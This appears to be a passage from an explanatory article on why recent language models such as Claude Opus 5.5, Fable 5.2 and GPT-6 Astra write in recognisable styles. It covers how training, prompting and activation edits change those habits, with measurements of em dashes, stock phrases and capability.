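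The method needs tags from the beginning. When the researchers added them only in SFT, variety stayed close to that of ordinary SFT, so a company can't repair an existing model this way. The researchers also didn't try RL, which scores the whole rollout, including the tags. It could therefore narrow the choice of tags again unless developers shielded them during RL too.

Their other results suggest that sameness gets worse as models improve. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models told more varied stories, while larger tuned models told less varied ones. Springer and colleagues attribute this to bigger models more closely matching the narrow examples they are tuned on. With annotations, variety again rose with size on two of three chat benchmarks.

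### Instructions

Users can tell a model how to write, even though they can't retrain it. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic supplies a paragraph against "mannered prose", defined as metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. The DAIR.AI Academy reprints the paragraph in its tutorial *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1*. One example is "a dial worth turning" for "a parameter worth varying". The paragraph explains that such prose makes the reader do extra work and that metaphors bring in unintended meanings. It ends by telling the model to use the literal phrase when there is one.

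According to the tutorial, this works better than "be concise", which doesn't identify the phrases to remove. "Be concise" could backfire with Claudish, which already leaves too much out. The tutorial has no measurements, though.

Anthropic also recommends telling Claude what to do instead of what to avoid. Its *Prompting best practices* compares a flat ban on ellipses with a better instruction, which explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. A model that knows the reason can also avoid other things that don't work when spoken.

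A ban on a word has a further weakness, which is easiest to see when software blocks the word completely. If a model would have written word w with probability p(w), every other word v now has probability

$$p'(v) = \frac{p(v)}{1 - p(w)}$$

Suppose that when a model describes a point as important, it writes "crucial" 50% of the time, "vital" 30% and "this matters" 20%. Blocking "crucial" raises "vital" to 60% and "this matters" to 40%, so the reader sees just as many of these descriptions as before. Reducing their number requires making the model less likely to describe points as important at all.

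A reward that penalises "crucial" has much the same effect. In the best solution to the standard objective, the probability it loses goes to the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were. An instruction to avoid the word can have a broader effect, because the model may avoid similar phrases too. OpenAI evidently didn't rely on that with Codex, since its instruction named five other creatures besides goblins.

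No one has shown that instructions reduce a model's ability by much, but they do go out of date. Anthropic warns that a paragraph written for earlier models to discourage bullet points and headings can make Fable 5.1 leave out structure that the content needs, because it already uses less formatting than they did.

### Internal activity

PASTA, the edit that removes one direction from a model's internal activity, made most of the tested models' prose much harder to detect, but nobody checked what it did to mathematics or code. Zhu and colleagues' Qwen model is a reason for caution, since undoing its leaked thinking style also undid most of its gain in accuracy. Such an edit preserves a model's abilities only if the direction it removes encodes style and little else.

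### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, after months of complaints about Claude's prose. The release is the best public test of whether a leading company can fix a model's style without making the model less capable.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5 in coding, computer use, mathematical and scientific reasoning, and long professional tasks. Opus 5.5 also matched or beat Fable 5.1 on many tests. Opus 5 was a demanding baseline. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* had described it as close to Fable 5 in intelligence at half the price.

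For the prose, the most detailed evidence is Graphite's update to its study, which covers ten models and 9,974 matched topics. Graphite is a marketing agency, but it has published its articles and counts for others to check. These are the main figures, from Druck and from the report on the study by Franzen (2026), *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*:

| | Human articles | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
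|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from human word use | 0 | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.109 |
| Mannered prose (0–100) | 6.65 | 16.75 | 10.57 | 7.91 |
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | about as many as Opus 5 | 2.92 | 0.015 | far fewer than people |
| Tells | – | 2,666 | 2,548 | about 3,700 |

The mannered-prose score improved most. Opus 5 scored 10.1 points above the human level and Opus 5.5 scored 3.9 above it, so the gap shrank by about 60%. However, Claude Opus 5 assigned the scores, and a model may not be a good judge of its own mannerisms.

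Divergence, which measures how differently two collections of text use single words, fell by 19%. It can't detect odd combinations of ordinary words. Opus 5.5 writes "this matters" 116 times as often as people do, but both words are so common that the phrase hardly affects the score.

In these articles, Opus 5 already used em dashes about as often as people do, so Opus 5.5 moved away from human writing by dropping them. For chat, IT之家's *AI写作特征减少* (2026) ("AI writing traits decrease") reports different results from Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Em dashes in replies there fell from 15.2 to 0.8 per 1,000 words, and 10 of 12 writing measures moved in the direction that Arena considers better.

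Semicolons also fell, from 6.1 to 1.6, and the average sentence shrank from 12.1 words to 10.0. That is about 17 more sentences per 1,000 words, close to the 19 dashes and semicolons that disappeared. Claude seems to have mostly replaced dashes with full stops, though averages can't prove it.

The same kind of substitution happens with phrases. Opus 5 wrote "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, while Opus 5.5 writes "is especially helpful" 12 times as often as Opus 5. Сизов (2026) notes in *Opus 5.5 любить повторювати користувачам «це важливо»* ("Opus 5.5 likes to keep telling users 'this is important'") that Opus 5.5 now avoids "it's not X, it's Y" but still writes "it's more than X, it's Y". Druck found a pattern like the second one at 98 times the human rate.

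Anthropic hasn't explained publicly which training change was responsible. Its prompting guide lists five ways in which Opus 5.5 differs from Opus 5, and prose style isn't one of them. Druck guessed in an interview with Franzen that developers test for particular tells and try to remove them. That would explain why the most famous tell fell by 99% and the total by 4%.

The work on style didn't stop Opus 5.5 from becoming more capable, but the model might have been slightly more capable without it. Outsiders can't tell, because the two models differ in many ways.

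### Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra

Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks it first of 74 models on the company's index of ability. It scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a difficult programming test, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1, according to DoNews' *“话痨”Fable 5.2* ("'Chatterbox' Fable 5.2").

Fable's style had been changing for some time. Parrott and Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, found the first Fable hard to understand and Fable 5.1 both friendlier and more powerful. But friendlier didn't mean less dense. Artificial Analysis asked various models the same 900 questions, without a system prompt, and Fable 5.1 came out in the 100th percentile for information density. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 gives the results in *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026) ("Claude has given up 99% of its dashes, but people are catching the 'AI flavour'"):

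| | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per reply | 6.4 | about 0.05 |
| Information density (percentile) | 100 | 55 |
| Breadth of information (percentile) | 96 | 47 |
| Giving the answer first (percentile) | 36 | 86 |

Replies were also 43% shorter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's announcement that testers found the new models clearer than earlier ones. But Fable 5.2 won only an estimated 25% of comparisons with Fable 5.1 on which model sounded more natural. Removing dashes and detail made the replies more direct without making them sound more like a person. Some readers will miss the detail.

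Only Fable 5.2's replies to the user are brief. At its highest setting, it generated 275 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with a median of 72.8 million. It seems to do a lot of work and then summarize it in a short reply, which is a good combination if ability depends on the work and only the reply has to be readable.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra moved the other way on Graphite's main measure, divergence from human word use. It scored 0.109, up from 0.101 for GPT-5.6 Sol and about twice the score of Opus 5.5. The model is very capable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Yet its prose is less mannered than Claude's. It has a different habit, saying what things are not, as in "not simply", which Druck measured at 12 times the human rate.

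### Is strangeness the price of ability?

A model probably doesn't need the strange habits in its final replies to keep its ability. A correct proof or bug report can nearly always be written plainly, and the model can do that after it has done the work. The chain of thought is different because its wording can help produce the answer, as QwQ's English words did in mathematics.

The tells are also evidence that models don't need them to be capable. Druck found that 65% of them belong to only one family of models. If solving hard problems required "this matters" or "not simply", the strongest models would share these phrases. Heavy training may still always produce some oddities, and which ones may be a matter of chance.

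Neglect is a good explanation for the famous habits. In August 2026, cmart predicted in a blog post that the market would push Anthropic to tone down Claude's voice, and Opus 5.5 came out seven weeks later. cmart also wondered whether Anthropic kept the voice on purpose, so that observant readers could recognise Claude's text. If so, Anthropic has since given up the best-known marker.

New habits keep appearing, probably because each round of training has new rewards and examples that favour some phrases by accident. Neglect doesn't explain them. Claude's total has fallen with each version Druck counted, from 3,746 tells in Opus 4 to 3,059 in Opus 4.6, 2,666 in Opus 5 and 2,548 in Opus 5.5, so new tells have not fully replaced the ones that disappeared. GPT's total rose slightly in its latest comparison.

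One person who wrote all 9,974 articles would have plenty of tells too, so zero tells would be the wrong goal. To get closer to a human level, a developer would need a target that covers phrases nobody has complained about yet. The developer could train the model directly against a detector, but the model could still pick up oddities the detector misses.
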